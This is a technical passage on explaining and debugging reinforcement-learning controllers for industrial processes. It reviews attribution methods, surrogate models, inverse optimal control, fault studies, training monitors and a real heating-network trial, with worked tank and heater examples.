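Probing is the simplest method. An engineer chooses some inputs, feeds them to the policy and records the command. For the tank, this could mean fixing the set point at 8 cm, sweeping the level from 0 to 12 cm and plotting the valve opening. The opening should fall as the level rises, so the engineer should investigate any bump in the curve. Probing works on any policy, but it covers only a small part of what the policy can do, because six inputs with ten values each give a million combinations.

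A gradient is the change in the command per unit change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If a 0.1 cm drop in level opens the valve by 0.5 percentage points, the gradient has a size of 5 points per centimetre. Software can calculate it directly from the network's weights. However, it describes only the effect of small changes. Once the valve is fully open, a slightly lower level has no further effect, so the gradient is zero even if a low level is the reason the valve opened.

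Shapley values avoid this problem by comparing the command with a reference command and dividing the difference between the inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff between players, and SHAP is the usual software for calculating them. Suppose that a policy gives these valve openings:

| | Set point 2 cm | Set point 8 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the set point | 30% | 60% |
| Level 1 cm below the set point | 50% | 100% |

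The valve is now at 100%, and the reference is the 30% opening in the top left, which leaves 70 points to divide between the level error and the set point. Changing the error first adds 20 points (30% to 50%), and changing the set point then adds 50. Changing the set point first adds 30 points, and changing the error then adds 40. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points to the error and 40 to the set point.

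The attribution depends on the reference. If the tank always runs at 8 cm, the natural reference is 60%, and the method then attributes all 40 points of the difference to the error, even though the policy and the command are the same in both cases. In practice, SHAP averages over many reference states, so an operator needs to know which states the engineer chose.

### The compressed-air study

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied all three methods to a policy for a factory's compressed-air system. The system has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. They trained the policy with PPO in a simulator based on two weeks of factory measurements. The reward penalised electricity cost, excess pressure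 and too much switching. The policy's inputs were the pressure, the load on each compressor, and a forecast of air demand for the next one, three or five steps of 5 seconds. In a simulation of one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's own controller.

To probe the policy, Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and varied the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. Output rose smoothly with demand in a version with one compressor, but in jumps with three. They interpret the jumps as the policy bringing in another compressor, which gives an operator an ordinary reason for a command that would otherwise look abrupt. However, the network has a memory component, so its response to a fixed input may also depend on earlier inputs.

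The gradients, averaged over 800 random states, showed that pressure had the most influence, followed by the first forecast value, and that the compressor loads had little. Shapley values for 120 states, with 1,024 others as the reference, mostly gave the same order. The exception was the version with three compressors and three forecast values, where the Shapley values ranked one compressor's load above the first forecast value and the gradients ranked it below. Both rankings can be correct, because gradients measure the effect of small changes and Shapley values measure the effect of large ones. But an operator who sees only one ranking could draw the wrong conclusion about which inputs matter.

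The Shapley values also explain only the sum of the commands to all the compressors. They can't explain why the policy moved load from one compressor to another, which an operator may well ask, because such a move leaves the sum unchanged.

Bezold and colleagues repeated the analysis on a policy trained for only five iterations. The load on one compressor was now the most influential input, ahead of pressure and forecast demand. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy has learned plausible control. It seems at least as likely that the attribution correctly described a bad policy and so was a useful warning. Such a warning would not be reliable, though, because the compressor's load also outranked forecast demand in the fully trained policy.

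They also argue that this level of interpretability supports use in safety-critical plants, although elsewhere they call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions first. The attributions add little to the case for safety, because the calculation involves the policy but not the plant. In the tank example, if the hole in the floor becomes blocked, the same inputs still open the valve fully, with 30 points attributed to the error and 40 to the set point, but the tank overflows instead of refilling. Attribution can still help with a fault. If it shows that the valve is open because of a low reading from the level sensor, but the tank is visibly full, the operator knows to check the sensor.

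### Counterfactual trajectories and TalkToAgent

To find out what another command would have done, an engineer can run the simulator twice from the same state, once with the policy's command and once with the alternative, and compare the results. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model this method and other explanation tools, so that users can ask questions in ordinary words. The model chooses a tool, runs it and explains the output.

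One test of an explanation method used a simulated system of four tanks and a policy trained by SAC. Two pumps feed the tanks, and the upper two tanks drain into the lower two. The controller has to keep both lower levels at their set points. Because each pump affects both lower levels, correcting one level can disturb the other. After some changes of set point, a level first moves the wrong way, called an inverse response.

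The policy's command 4,000 seconds into the run looks like a mistake, which makes it a good case for an explanation. TalkToAgent splits the expected reward into its parts and plots each one over time. For this command, the plot showed that the policy first reduced the large error in the second tank and then brought both levels to their set points.

Users can ask about three kinds of alternative. The first is a fixed command, such as 2.5 volts on one pump and 7.5 on the other for 200 seconds. The second is a change of style, such as "more conservative" control. The language model turns this request into a number α, and the program passes the policy's commands through a low-pass filter with b = 1 − α. An α of 0.3 makes the pump voltage change more gradually. For "aggressive" control, α is above 1, which makes the voltage overshoot the policy's command. The third is a different controller, such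 as one that switches the pumps between two voltages, and the language model writes the code for it.

With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, the program chose the right kind of tool for an average of 97.5% of 90 test questions over ten repeats. The smallest model tested scored 85% without examples. These figures measure only how well the program interpreted users' questions, and the right tool can still produce a false explanation.

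Writing new controllers was harder. Kim and colleagues made ten requests, repeated them seven times and allowed up to ten attempts at each. Some of the code ran without errors but did not do what was requested. For example, one controller was supposed to run a pump at maximum whenever a tank was below a certain level, but did not do so consistently. A second language model caught this by comparing the simulated commands with the request. A third, which diagnosed errors and suggested corrections, greatly reduced the number of failures. However, an attempt counted as a success if the code ran and the second model found no mismatch, so the results do not measure how many errors that model missed.

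Kim and colleagues found a mistake in their SHAP code and report that it does not change their conclusions, although the corrected attributions differ slightly from those in their main figure. The language model had already written a fluent explanation of the faulty values and had no way to detect the mistake.

The other problem arises with the question of why the policy should not issue the opposite commands for 200 seconds to avoid the inverse response in the first tank. In Kim and colleagues' reading of the simulation, the opposite commands immediately reduced that response but worsened the one in the second tank. According to an answer from the language model, printed in their supplement, the opposite commands amplified the inverse response and destabilised both levels. Both accounts give reasons against the opposite commands, but the language model's answer omits the benefit the user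 had asked about, and therefore the tradeoff between the two tanks.

A counterfactual trajectory also depends on the simulator. A simulator that doesn't model overflow, like the double-tank simulator, would predict a level above the rim for a command that makes the real tank overflow. The policy's simulated future would have the same error.

### Surrogates that match commands but not behaviour

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, an influential method for building one, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements that ends in a command. It runs the tree on the simulated plant, records the states the plant reaches, looks up the policy's command in each of them, and refits the tree to the enlarged data set. It gives more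 weight to states where a wrong command would do the most harm. Using states reached under the tree's control matters because the tree's small errors can take the plant into states that the policy would never have reached.

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use fuzzy rules instead of a tree. For example, a rule might give the force on a cart when a pendulum's speed is "negative" and its angle is "neutral". A state can belong partly to several categories, so the surrogate's command is a weighted average of the outputs of several rules. One surrogate can cover the whole range of states, the neighbourhood of one state or a region of intermediate size.

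Yin and colleagues measured the surrogate's fidelity in two ways on a simulated pendulum, whose controller was itself fuzzy and not trained by reinforcement learning. They compared the surrogate's commands with the controller's near 50 starting states. They also let the surrogate control the pendulum from each state and compared the resulting motion with the motion the controller produced. Both columns give root-mean-square errors.

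| Surrogate and the data it was fitted to | Error in command | Error in angle during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| States near the starting point | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| The same, then the whole range as well | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then simulated runs as well | 2.5 | 0.0012 |
| Ten local surrogates, combined by rules | 1.6 | 0.0007 |

The second surrogate's commands were 20 times as accurate as the first's near the starting point, but the pendulum's motion was no closer to the original because the pendulum soon left the region where the surrogate was accurate. Adding data from the whole range made the commands slightly less accurate but cut the error in the motion to about a seventh. An engineer should therefore test a surrogate by running it in the policy's place in the simulator, as well as by comparing single commands.

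The errors in the table are for the full version of these surrogates, in which each rule ends in a formula. To make the rules readable for operators, Yin and colleagues replace each formula with a single average force. These simplified rules must be less accurate.

Their second test used a PPO-trained policy that steers a small wheeled robot around three obstacles. They reduced its 14 inputs to five, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and explained only how sharply the robot turned, not which way. The fuzzy surrogate accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in the command, depending on the map. LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear formula around one state, accounted for only 24% to 29%. The fuzzy surrogate still left at least a fifth of the variation unexplained, even though the direction of the turn was excluded.

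Yin and colleagues also checked how well each method's importance scores matched the estimated effect of each input. The correlation averaged 0.61 to 0.67 for their method and 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP, a modest difference given how much the scores varied between states. They estimated the effects from a smoothed approximation of the policy, so even in this test they did not compare the explanations with the policy itself.

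In one run, the surrogate showed that the robot turned mainly according to the direction of the nearest obstacle and that the obstacle's distance hardly mattered. This gives an engineer a good reason to test the robot at several distances from an obstacle, though it doesn't prove that the robot is unsafe.

### The objective a controller appears to follow

Inverse optimal control starts from a controller's behaviour and works out which objective would make that behaviour optimal. On the simple plant x′ = x + u, with u = −kx, suppose that the controller minimises the sum of qx² + u² over a long run. The weight q says how much an error matters relative to the effort of correcting it. Solving the optimal-control problem backwards gives:

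q = k² / (1 − k)

A gain of 0.5 gives q = 0.5, so the controller behaves as if its objective weighted squared error half as heavily as squared command. A gain of 0.9 gives q = 8.1. A gain of 1.9 still keeps the plant stable, but it gives q ≈ −4, which would mean that the objective rewards errors. No sensible objective of this form fits such a controller, which suggests that its gain is too high.

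Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, extend this to plants with several states. They record how the controller moves the plant, fit a linear model of the plant if none is available, and search for the weights whose optimal controller best reproduces the recorded motion. They tested the method on simulated MPC controllers because an MPC, unlike a learned policy, has known true weights to compare with the results.

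In the first test, the true weights on the two states were 0.3 and 0.1. When the MPC planned ten steps ahead, the method inferred similar weights, 0.265 and 0.112. When it planned only five steps ahead, the method inferred 0.014 and 0.041, so the second state appeared to matter more than the first. The MPC's stated objective was the same in both cases. With the shorter horizon, the MPC behaved like a controller with a longer horizon and different weights, and the inferred weights reproduced its motion better than the true ones did.

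The result is therefore an apparent objective. It describes the tradeoff in the controller's behaviour, which may not match the reward that the developers wrote. A low discount factor could distort the weights of a learned policy in the same way as a short horizon, although Porcari and colleagues did not test this.

The inferred objective also holds only near the conditions where the engineer recorded the data. With the weight on the command fixed at 1, the true weights on a pendulum's angle and speed were 1,000 and 100. When Porcari and colleagues allowed only one weight per state, as in the true objective, they inferred 64 for angle and 49 for speed with the pendulum upright, and 29 and 20 with it horizontal.

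### Explaining model predictive control

A fair comparison for learned policies is a real controller, whose commands can also be hard to understand. MPC has an explicit model and objective, but its commands can still puzzle operators because they respond to a forecast. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22°C with an upper limit of 25°C. The controller starts cooling because it predicts that sunshine will otherwise raise the temperature to 28°C three steps later. Gradients and Shapley values over the current measurements would not reveal this reason.

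The method uses information that MPC provides but a learned policy does not. When the solver finds the best commands, it also calculates a multiplier for each limit, which measures how much the cost function would fall if that limit were slightly looser. A limit that does not affect the solution has a multiplier of zero, so a large multiplier points to the limit behind the command. The method combines the multipliers with a map of physical causes and effects and with delays found in past data. It then solves the problem again without the action to check whether the plant would break the limit. Finally, a language model writes the explanation.

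For a greenhouse heater that came on at 05:30, LIME's explanation was that indoor and outdoor temperatures were low. The new method's explanation was that the greenhouse would otherwise have cooled to 17.5°C by 10:30, below its 18°C minimum. An operator can check the second explanation against the forecast.

Naagarajan and colleagues compared the explanations with reference answers written by people and scored how well they matched in meaning and facts, with 1 as the best score:

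| Plant | New method | LIME | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.311 | 0.357 |
| Building heating and ventilation | 0.394 | 0.225 | 0.324 |
| Chemical process | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.378 |

The new method did best on all three plants, but its scores are low for a controller whose objective is fully known, and its lead on the chemical process is small. Naagarajan and colleagues call its performance modest for safety-critical use. They expect a score of about 0.88 after two or three days of calibration for each plant. The 0.88 estimate needs independent confirmation, partly because they also quote a score of 0.61 for a version without past data, which scored 0.324 in their own comparison.

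The method needs access to the optimisation problem, so it cannot explain a policy trained by model-free reinforcement learning. For such a policy, an engineer can simulate what would happen without a command, but has no multipliers to show which limit affected it.

### Whether explanations help operators

None of these studies measured whether an explanation helps an operator notice a bad command or intervene correctly. Bezold and colleagues judged for themselves whether their policy's responses were plausible, and Kim and colleagues did the same with their language model's answers. Yin and colleagues' "simulated user experiment" is a scenario about an imagined engineer.

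Naagarajan and colleagues asked experts to rate the explanations on a five-point scale. The 155 ratings averaged 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, with agreement scores of 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Naagarajan and colleagues warn that explanations may lead operators to rely too heavily on automation, and they leave trials in working plants to future research.

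Ratings can't show whether an explanation is useful, because a useless one may still be persuasive. Suppose operators accept 70% of both good and bad commands without explanations, and 90% of both with them. The explanations have increased the operators' trust, and they reject fewer good commands, but the plant is less safe because they now catch only 10% of the bad commands instead of 30%.

A better test would show operators a mix of sound and faulty commands on a simulator and explain the commands to only half of them. Researchers would count the faults each group caught and the good commands it overrode, and time its decisions. Some of the explanations should be wrong, since the language-model results show that this will happen in practice.

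Until such results exist, the case for using explanations is stronger during development, when engineers have time to check them. An odd attribution or rule can lead engineers to try a new test, change the reward or retrain the controller. The Japanese oil company ENEOS retrained a controller when its behaviour was hard to explain.

### Policies that are readable by design

Another option is to control the plant with the readable model itself. If a decision tree sets the valve, how closely it matches a network no longer matters, because the tree is the policy. An assessor can follow each branch and test the same tree that will control the plant.

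A partly readable design uses reinforcement learning to choose a PID controller's gains, as in the Alberta pump study. If the policy keeps adjusting the gains during operation, as in Maitan and colleagues' hydraulic controller, an engineer can see how the current gains produced a command but not why the network chose those gains.

Using a readable model means accepting worse performance or a larger model. A tree with eight endings can set a valve to only eight positions. If the tree sets the valve to 40% on one side of a 7.5 cm level threshold and 55% on the other, sensor noise near 7.5 cm will make the valve chatter between the two positions. A larger tree can have smaller jumps, but it is harder to read. Bezold and colleagues also warn that trees and rule tables that imitate a network may be reliable only where there was plenty of training data.

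Fuzzy rules blend smoothly into one another, but their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three categories per input and a rule for every combination, two inputs need 9 rules, five need 243, and the robot's 14 would need almost 4.8 million. Yin and colleagues keep the robot's rules readable by using only the two or three most influential inputs. However, dropping an input can make control much worse. For example, a policy for the double tank that ignores the upper tank's level cannot account for water about to flow into the lower tank.

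The size of the loss depends on the plant, so a developer has to measure it by running the readable policy and the network on the same simulator, with the same faults and the same measures of wear. If the results are close, the readable policy is easier to defend. It still needs testing, because a readable rule can be unsafe. On the simple plant, for example, a gain of 2.1 is readable but unstable, although an engineer can discover the instability with one line of arithmetic.

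## Fault studies and tools for diagnosing a failed training run

Training can fail because the task is too hard or because the program has a bug. The learning curve can look the same in both cases, and many bugs produce no error message. Developers therefore need to know which bugs are common, what to record during training, and which causes to check first.

### Faults that developers report

For *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues read 329 posts with accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 432 closed issues on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss bugs. After excluding general coding errors, bugs in the libraries themselves and unclear cases, they were left with 27 faults of 11 types.

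The four categories of fault types are interaction with the environment (the simulator or plant), exploration, updates to the networks, and the networks' output layer. Network updates are the largest category. Of 19 developers who answered a follow-up survey, 89% had encountered missing exploration, and 63% rated it both serious and hard to fix.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, studied developers who use ready-made algorithms, as most process engineers would. From 2,787 items they derived 48 types of fault, including commands that weren't normalised, badly scaled measurements, wrong end-of-episode flags and too little training. Only six of the 11 earlier types reappeared, partly because people who use a library don't write their own update rules. Two researchers labelled each item, and at first they often disagreed about what had gone wrong, even though they had the code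 and an accepted answer. Their agreement score was 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.93 only after they had discussed the conflicts.

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, sorted 927 Stack Overflow posts by topic and then surveyed 65 developers. The two sources gave very different results:

| Problem | Share of posts | Share of surveyed developers who had faced it |
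|---|---|---|
| Understanding the theory | 28.6% | 48% |
| Using a library's functions | 14.8% | 38% |
| Designing a solution | 11.2% | 75% |
| Building or connecting the environment | 1.6% | 83% |

Morovati and colleagues attribute the high share of theory questions to beginners, since most of the surveyed developers had at least a year's experience. Whatever the reason, the number of posts about a problem is a poor guide to how often it occurs. For a plant, the environment is probably the most important row in the table, but it would rank near the bottom by number of posts.

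Public samples also leave out much of what can go wrong on industrial equipment. Engineers can't post a confidential plant model on a forum, and developers don't report faults they never notice. All three studies also kept only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer. Neither list of fault types has a category for a drifting sensor, a sticking valve or a control system that overrides the policy's command. Both also lack categories for hidden simulator bugs and safety-layer failures, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes among common failure modes.

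### Faults that the learning curve does not reveal

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how easily faults in the data passed between the simulator and the training program escape notice. They trained PPO on a pendulum and three simulated robots and corrupted this data, for example by replacing a measurement with the previous one, setting a reward to zero, or clipping commands to half their range. Some faults changed a single value and others changed every value.

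Checking that the return had improved by a fixed amount detected a fault in at most one run in ten when the fault affected up to 10% of values. When every value was wrong, the check detected 33% to 48% of faulty runs, depending on the task. It missed the pendulum's clipped commands in all three runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs detected the clipping, but a developer whose program contains an unknown fault has no fault-free runs to compare with.

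Most of the missed faults did little harm to the policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. Gou and Lu warn that this may not hold for long tasks, replay buffers or real machines. Even a fault that does not harm the policy can corrupt the training record, and a developer comparing two methods might mistake the fault's effect for a difference between the methods.

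Gou and Lu propose a *step ledger*. One program beside the environment and another beside the trainer each record every measurement, command, reward and end-of-episode flag, and the developer compares the two records step by step. The ledger revealed the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it and raised no false alarm in 81 others. It added about 3% to training time on the pendulum. The perfect detection rate follows from the design, because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between the environment side and the trainer side. The ledger can't detect an error inside the simulator.

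Such faults also occur in published software. In one mode, version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, omitted the first reward of most episodes from its statistics. Version 1.22 of PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, converted some continuous commands to whole numbers, which would typically turn a valve opening of 0.6 into 0.

### What to record during training

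The return alone rarely identifies a cause, so it makes sense to record other signals from the start:

| Signal | Warning sign | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and achieved return | The critic predicts far more than the policy earns | Overestimation, wrong rewards or wrong termination |
| Critic loss, the squared gap between the critic's estimate and its target | Growth without limit | Divergence, too high a learning rate or unscaled rewards |
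| Policy entropy, the randomness of the commands | Early collapse, no decline or strong swings | Too little exploration, wrong gradients or too high a learning rate |
| Size of each policy change | Sudden jumps | Too high a learning rate, or new data very unlike the old |
| Share of commands at their limits | Close to 100% | Wrong scaling, a saturated network or a reward that favours extremes |
| Inactive network units, whose output no longer responds to the input | A rising share | Unscaled inputs, large updates or loss of plasticity |
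| Reward by component | One component dwarfs the rest | Wrong weights or mixed units |
| Simulator errors | Infinite or physically impossible values | A solver failure, or a state outside the model's valid range |

The critic loss is harder to interpret than the loss in supervised learning. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, point out that the training data change as the policy changes, so the loss need not follow performance. It can rise when a better policy reaches unfamiliar states, and it can be close to zero for a useless policy whose return is easy to predict.

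A fixed alarm threshold can also change its meaning during training. RLExplorer, the debugging tool that Bouchoucha and colleagues developed, measures policy change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and warns when it exceeds 0.1. If a Gaussian policy keeps the same standard deviation σ and its mean command moves by δ, then:

KL = δ² / (2σ²)

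When σ is 5 percentage points of valve opening, the alarm sounds if the mean moves 2.2 points. Late in training, when σ might be 1 point, a move of 0.45 points triggers it, so alarms can become more frequent even though the valve moves less.

### Diagnosing a heater that barely heats

Suppose a 10 kW heater warms a stirred tank of water in a room at 20°C. Each kilowatt eventually raises the water temperature by 5°C, and the water completes 63% of any temperature change in ten minutes. The set point is 50°C, which needs 6 kW. The controller sends a command every 30 seconds, and the reward is minus the temperature error.

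The policy's command is a fraction from 0 to 1, but the simulator treats it as a percentage from 0 to 100. A full command of 1 therefore produces 1% power, or 0.1 kW, and the water never gets warmer than 20.5°C. Over 200 steps, random commands get a total reward of about −5,955 and the best possible policy gets about −5,910, so the learning curve looks flat. With the right scaling, a good controller would get about −230.

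Most of the training signals look healthy. The critic predicts the poor return accurately, the entropy declines gradually, and the policy changes are small. The one clue is that almost every command is at its upper limit, because the program has correctly learned that more heat is better. More exploration, a larger network or longer training would not help.

#### Check the environment first

The easiest test is to run a controller that already works, such as the tank's PID, in the same environment. Here its integral term drives the command up to 1, but the water stays near 20.5°C. Since a working controller fails too, the developer can stop adjusting the learning algorithm. The PID must send its commands through the same code as the policy. If it sends 60 directly to the simulator, the water will reach 50°C and the developer will wrongly conclude that the environment is sound.

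A step test then checks units, signs and delays. The developer holds the command at 0, switches it to 1 and plots the temperature. It should rise by about 32°C in ten minutes, but it rises by only 0.3°C. A factor of 100 strongly suggests that a fraction has been confused with a percentage. A fall in temperature would reveal a wrong sign, and the time before the temperature first changes gives the delay. A step ledger would not help here, because both sides would record the command as 1, though in different units.

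Termination labels need a separate test. The critic's target should still include future rewards when an episode stops at a time limit, because the plant would have carried on, but not when a high-temperature trip shuts the heater down, because the episode has really ended. Gou and Lu labelled every time limit on the pendulum as a real ending, and neither check of the learning curve detected the error in any of the three runs.

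Real terminations can also reward the wrong behavior. With an average error of 2°C and a discount factor of 0.99, the tank's discounted future rewards add up to −200. If a trip ends the episode without a penalty, the policy gets a higher return by overheating the tank than by controlling it. A developer can detect this by deliberately triggering a trip and comparing its return with the PID controller's.

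#### Then check the learning program

If training still fails after the developer corrects the scaling, the next step is a reduced task with one starting temperature, one set point, and no noise or delay. Siraskar's valve controller began to learn only after a similar simplification. On a task this small, the developer can try every constant command from 0% to 100%. The best one earns about −600 on the corrected heater, so a trained policy should do better. With the same search before the correction, the developer would have found that no constant command could earn more than −5,910.

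If the reduced task fails too, the developer can try to overfit the critic to about 20 recorded steps with fixed targets. A network with thousands of weights should reproduce 20 numbers almost exactly. If it can't, the fault is probably in the gradient calculation, the loss or the input scaling. The actor needs its own tiny case, such as a one-step task where the right command is full power for cold water and none for hot.

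Varying the seed comes later because it takes several full training runs. If every run stalls at the same return, as with the heater, a systematic fault is likely. If only some runs stall, exploration or unstable updates are more likely causes, although an occasional failure can easily go unseen in a handful of runs.

The training settings are worth adjusting only after that, one at a time and with the same set of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes changing one thing per version while training a language model to fix software bugs. This stopped the run from collapsing and tied each fix to a cause, but the model still did not solve meaningfully more bugs. Changing one setting at a time can also miss settings that work only in combination.

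### Automated debuggers

Some tools automate parts of this work. Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, which searches a program's code for known fault patterns without running it. RLExplorer checks signals while the program trains, then displays a warning with likely causes and remedies.

| Tool | Faults detected | False alarms | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLinter | 75%, in tests on 21 programs | None | None |
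| RLExplorer | 10 of 12, in 11 programs | Not measured | 16% |
| Step ledger | All, in 585 runs | None in 81 runs | 3% |

These detection rates are not comparable, because each tool was tested on different faults. DRLinter covers only deep Q-learning, and its developers inserted the faults in 15 of its 21 test programs. Nine of RLExplorer's 11 test programs balanced a pole on a cart, and none controlled a process plant. RLExplorer's tests were also not independent of its checks, because many of the checks are based on the 2021 list of fault types, and one of the test programs is the example that introduces that list.

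RLExplorer's false alarms may be a bigger problem on a plant than in these tests. It sometimes gave warnings that the forum answers didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged these extra warnings relevant to the main fault, but they did not run the tool on fault-free programs. One check warns when an agent repeats the same command more than ten times. A correctly working tank controller could trigger it by holding its valve steady at the set point.

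On the faulty heater, RLExplorer would probably warn about repeated commands and a low reward. It usually attributes repeated commands to the agent being stuck in a local optimum. That explanation would be wrong here, and more exploration would not fix the scaling. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that one symptom can have several causes.

They also asked 15 developers to find five faults in a short program. On average, the developers found 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then another 3.13 in ten minutes with RLExplorer. The difference suggests that the warnings were useful, but everyone used the tool second, after already spending 15 minutes on the same code. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which a developer with a failed run would not know.

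### Monitors that intervene

A monitor can also respond to what it detects by stopping training, slowing it down or returning to an earlier policy. The update filter that Rahn and colleagues tested is one example. Simpler monitors track the return and intervene when it drops.

Ordinary noise makes false alarms likely. Suppose a monitor tests a stable policy 100 times and stops training if a score falls more than two standard deviations below average. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, each test has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in 100 tests is 90%. Requiring two low scores in a row cuts this to about 5%, but the monitor then reacts one test later.

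To roll back a run, the program has to restore the critic, the optimiser's internal state and any replay buffer along with the policy's weights. Otherwise, the old policy will resume training with a critic and data from the failed period. The program should also draw new random numbers, because an exact repeat could lead to the same collapse.

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, propose a monitor that slows learning using a number they call "self-doubt". The number falls when training looks unstable and recovers slowly afterwards. The lower it is, the less each update changes the policy. They took 23 saved policies from a PPO training run and made training collapse by randomly reversing the actor's training signal for whether a command did better or worse than expected. They then compared how PPO recovered with and without the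 monitor.

The monitored version ended with the higher return in 13 cases and plain PPO in 10. On a measure of recovery efficiency, the split was 12 to 11. If the monitor had no effect, the monitored version would still, by chance, have the higher return in at least 13 of 23 cases about 34% of the time. The results looked better for moderate collapses, where the monitored version had the higher recovery efficiency in six of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to establish a benefit.

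Zhang, Su and Li claim in their abstract that their method has significantly fewer late failures than strong alternatives when rewards are corrupted, but their experiments corrupt the actor's learning signal instead. They compare the method only with plain PPO and a fixed reduction in the learning rate, which was tested on three policies without published scores. The method section defines the monitored signal as the variance of the critic's errors, while the experiments use the relative change in return from one update to the next. On a plant, the relative change could trigger the monitor needlessly when returns are close to zero, since a change from −2 to −3 counts as a 50% drop. The paper does not report how often the monitor slows a healthy run.

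No monitor of this kind would have helped with the heater, because its training was stable throughout. Slowing the training would only have meant finding the fault later.

### An industrial assessment from 2023

When the PID passes the replay test but the learned policy keeps failing, a plant owner may reasonably ask whether to continue. Badgwell and Bartusiak gave a sceptical answer in *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, presented at a 2023 meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). They proposed that industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free (holding the set point without a lasting error), nominally stable (stable when the plant behaves as its model predicts) and flexible.

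They concluded that deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They saw more promise in using it to tune those controllers, advise operators during upsets, and manage plant-wide disturbances such as weather changes. This was an expert judgement, and research has since continued in both directions. The 2025 compressed-air study used reinforcement learning for direct control, and the 2026 Alberta pump study used it to tune PID controllers.

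A failed run is easier to diagnose when the learning program tunes PID gains, because an engineer can enter those gains into an ordinary PID controller and test them in the simulator without the neural network. If the learned gains control the pump badly but others work well, the fault is in the learning program or its reward. If no gains work, the first things to check are the simulator and its connections.

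## Reports from reinforcement-learning controllers on real plants

In simulation, a learned controller for a factory heating network in Darmstadt cut operating costs by 18%, but on the real network it cost slightly more to run than the rule-based controller it replaced. Such comparisons are rare. Lademann, Clement and colleagues note in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that developers often benchmark optimised controllers in simulation without transferring them to the plant.

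### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The network at the ETA Research Factory heats production processes and buildings. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler adds heat. A controllable heat store lets the factory make heat when electricity prices are favourable and use it later. The water at the top of a separate buffer tank should be at 70°C in production mode and 55°C in building mode.

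Every 180 seconds, the policy chooses one of three options for each of the four devices. The two units and the boiler can be off or run at one of two set points, and the store can charge, discharge or stay idle, which gives 81 combinations. According to Lademann and colleagues, the developers trained the policy with PPO in a simulator that includes the factory's own low-level control. After calibration, the simulator's totals over two days were within 6% of the measured value for electricity and 5% for gas. But several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

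The reward combines the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for missing the target temperature, switching devices on, running the heat and power units too briefly and ending an episode early. The developers weighted these penalties using the rule-based controller as a reference. A mask keeps each heat and power unit running for at least three hours by removing the option to switch it off sooner. The fallback controller acts while the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank is outside the allowed range, which is 45 to 85°C in production mode.

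| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Plant, 3 days: rules | Plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
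| Total reward divided by days | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

On the plant, the learned policy did worse than the rules on everything except emissions. Most of the lost reward came from its larger temperature shortfall. The simulator correctly predicted the rule-based controller's shortfall of 1.1 K, but the learned policy's real shortfall was almost four times its simulated one. This is probably because the learned policy took the network into conditions that the simulator models less well. The store is a plausible source of error, because its water settles into layers of different temperatures and three sensors cannot show exactly how much heat it holds. A simulator that accurately reproduces the old controller's results may therefore still predict a new controller's results poorly.

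The policy constantly switched the store and left the second heat and power unit idle in simulation as well as on the plant, so the sim-to-real gap cannot be the main cause of this odd behaviour. Lademann and colleagues suspect the missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. The developers had deliberately left forecasts out to imitate a factory with fewer data sources.

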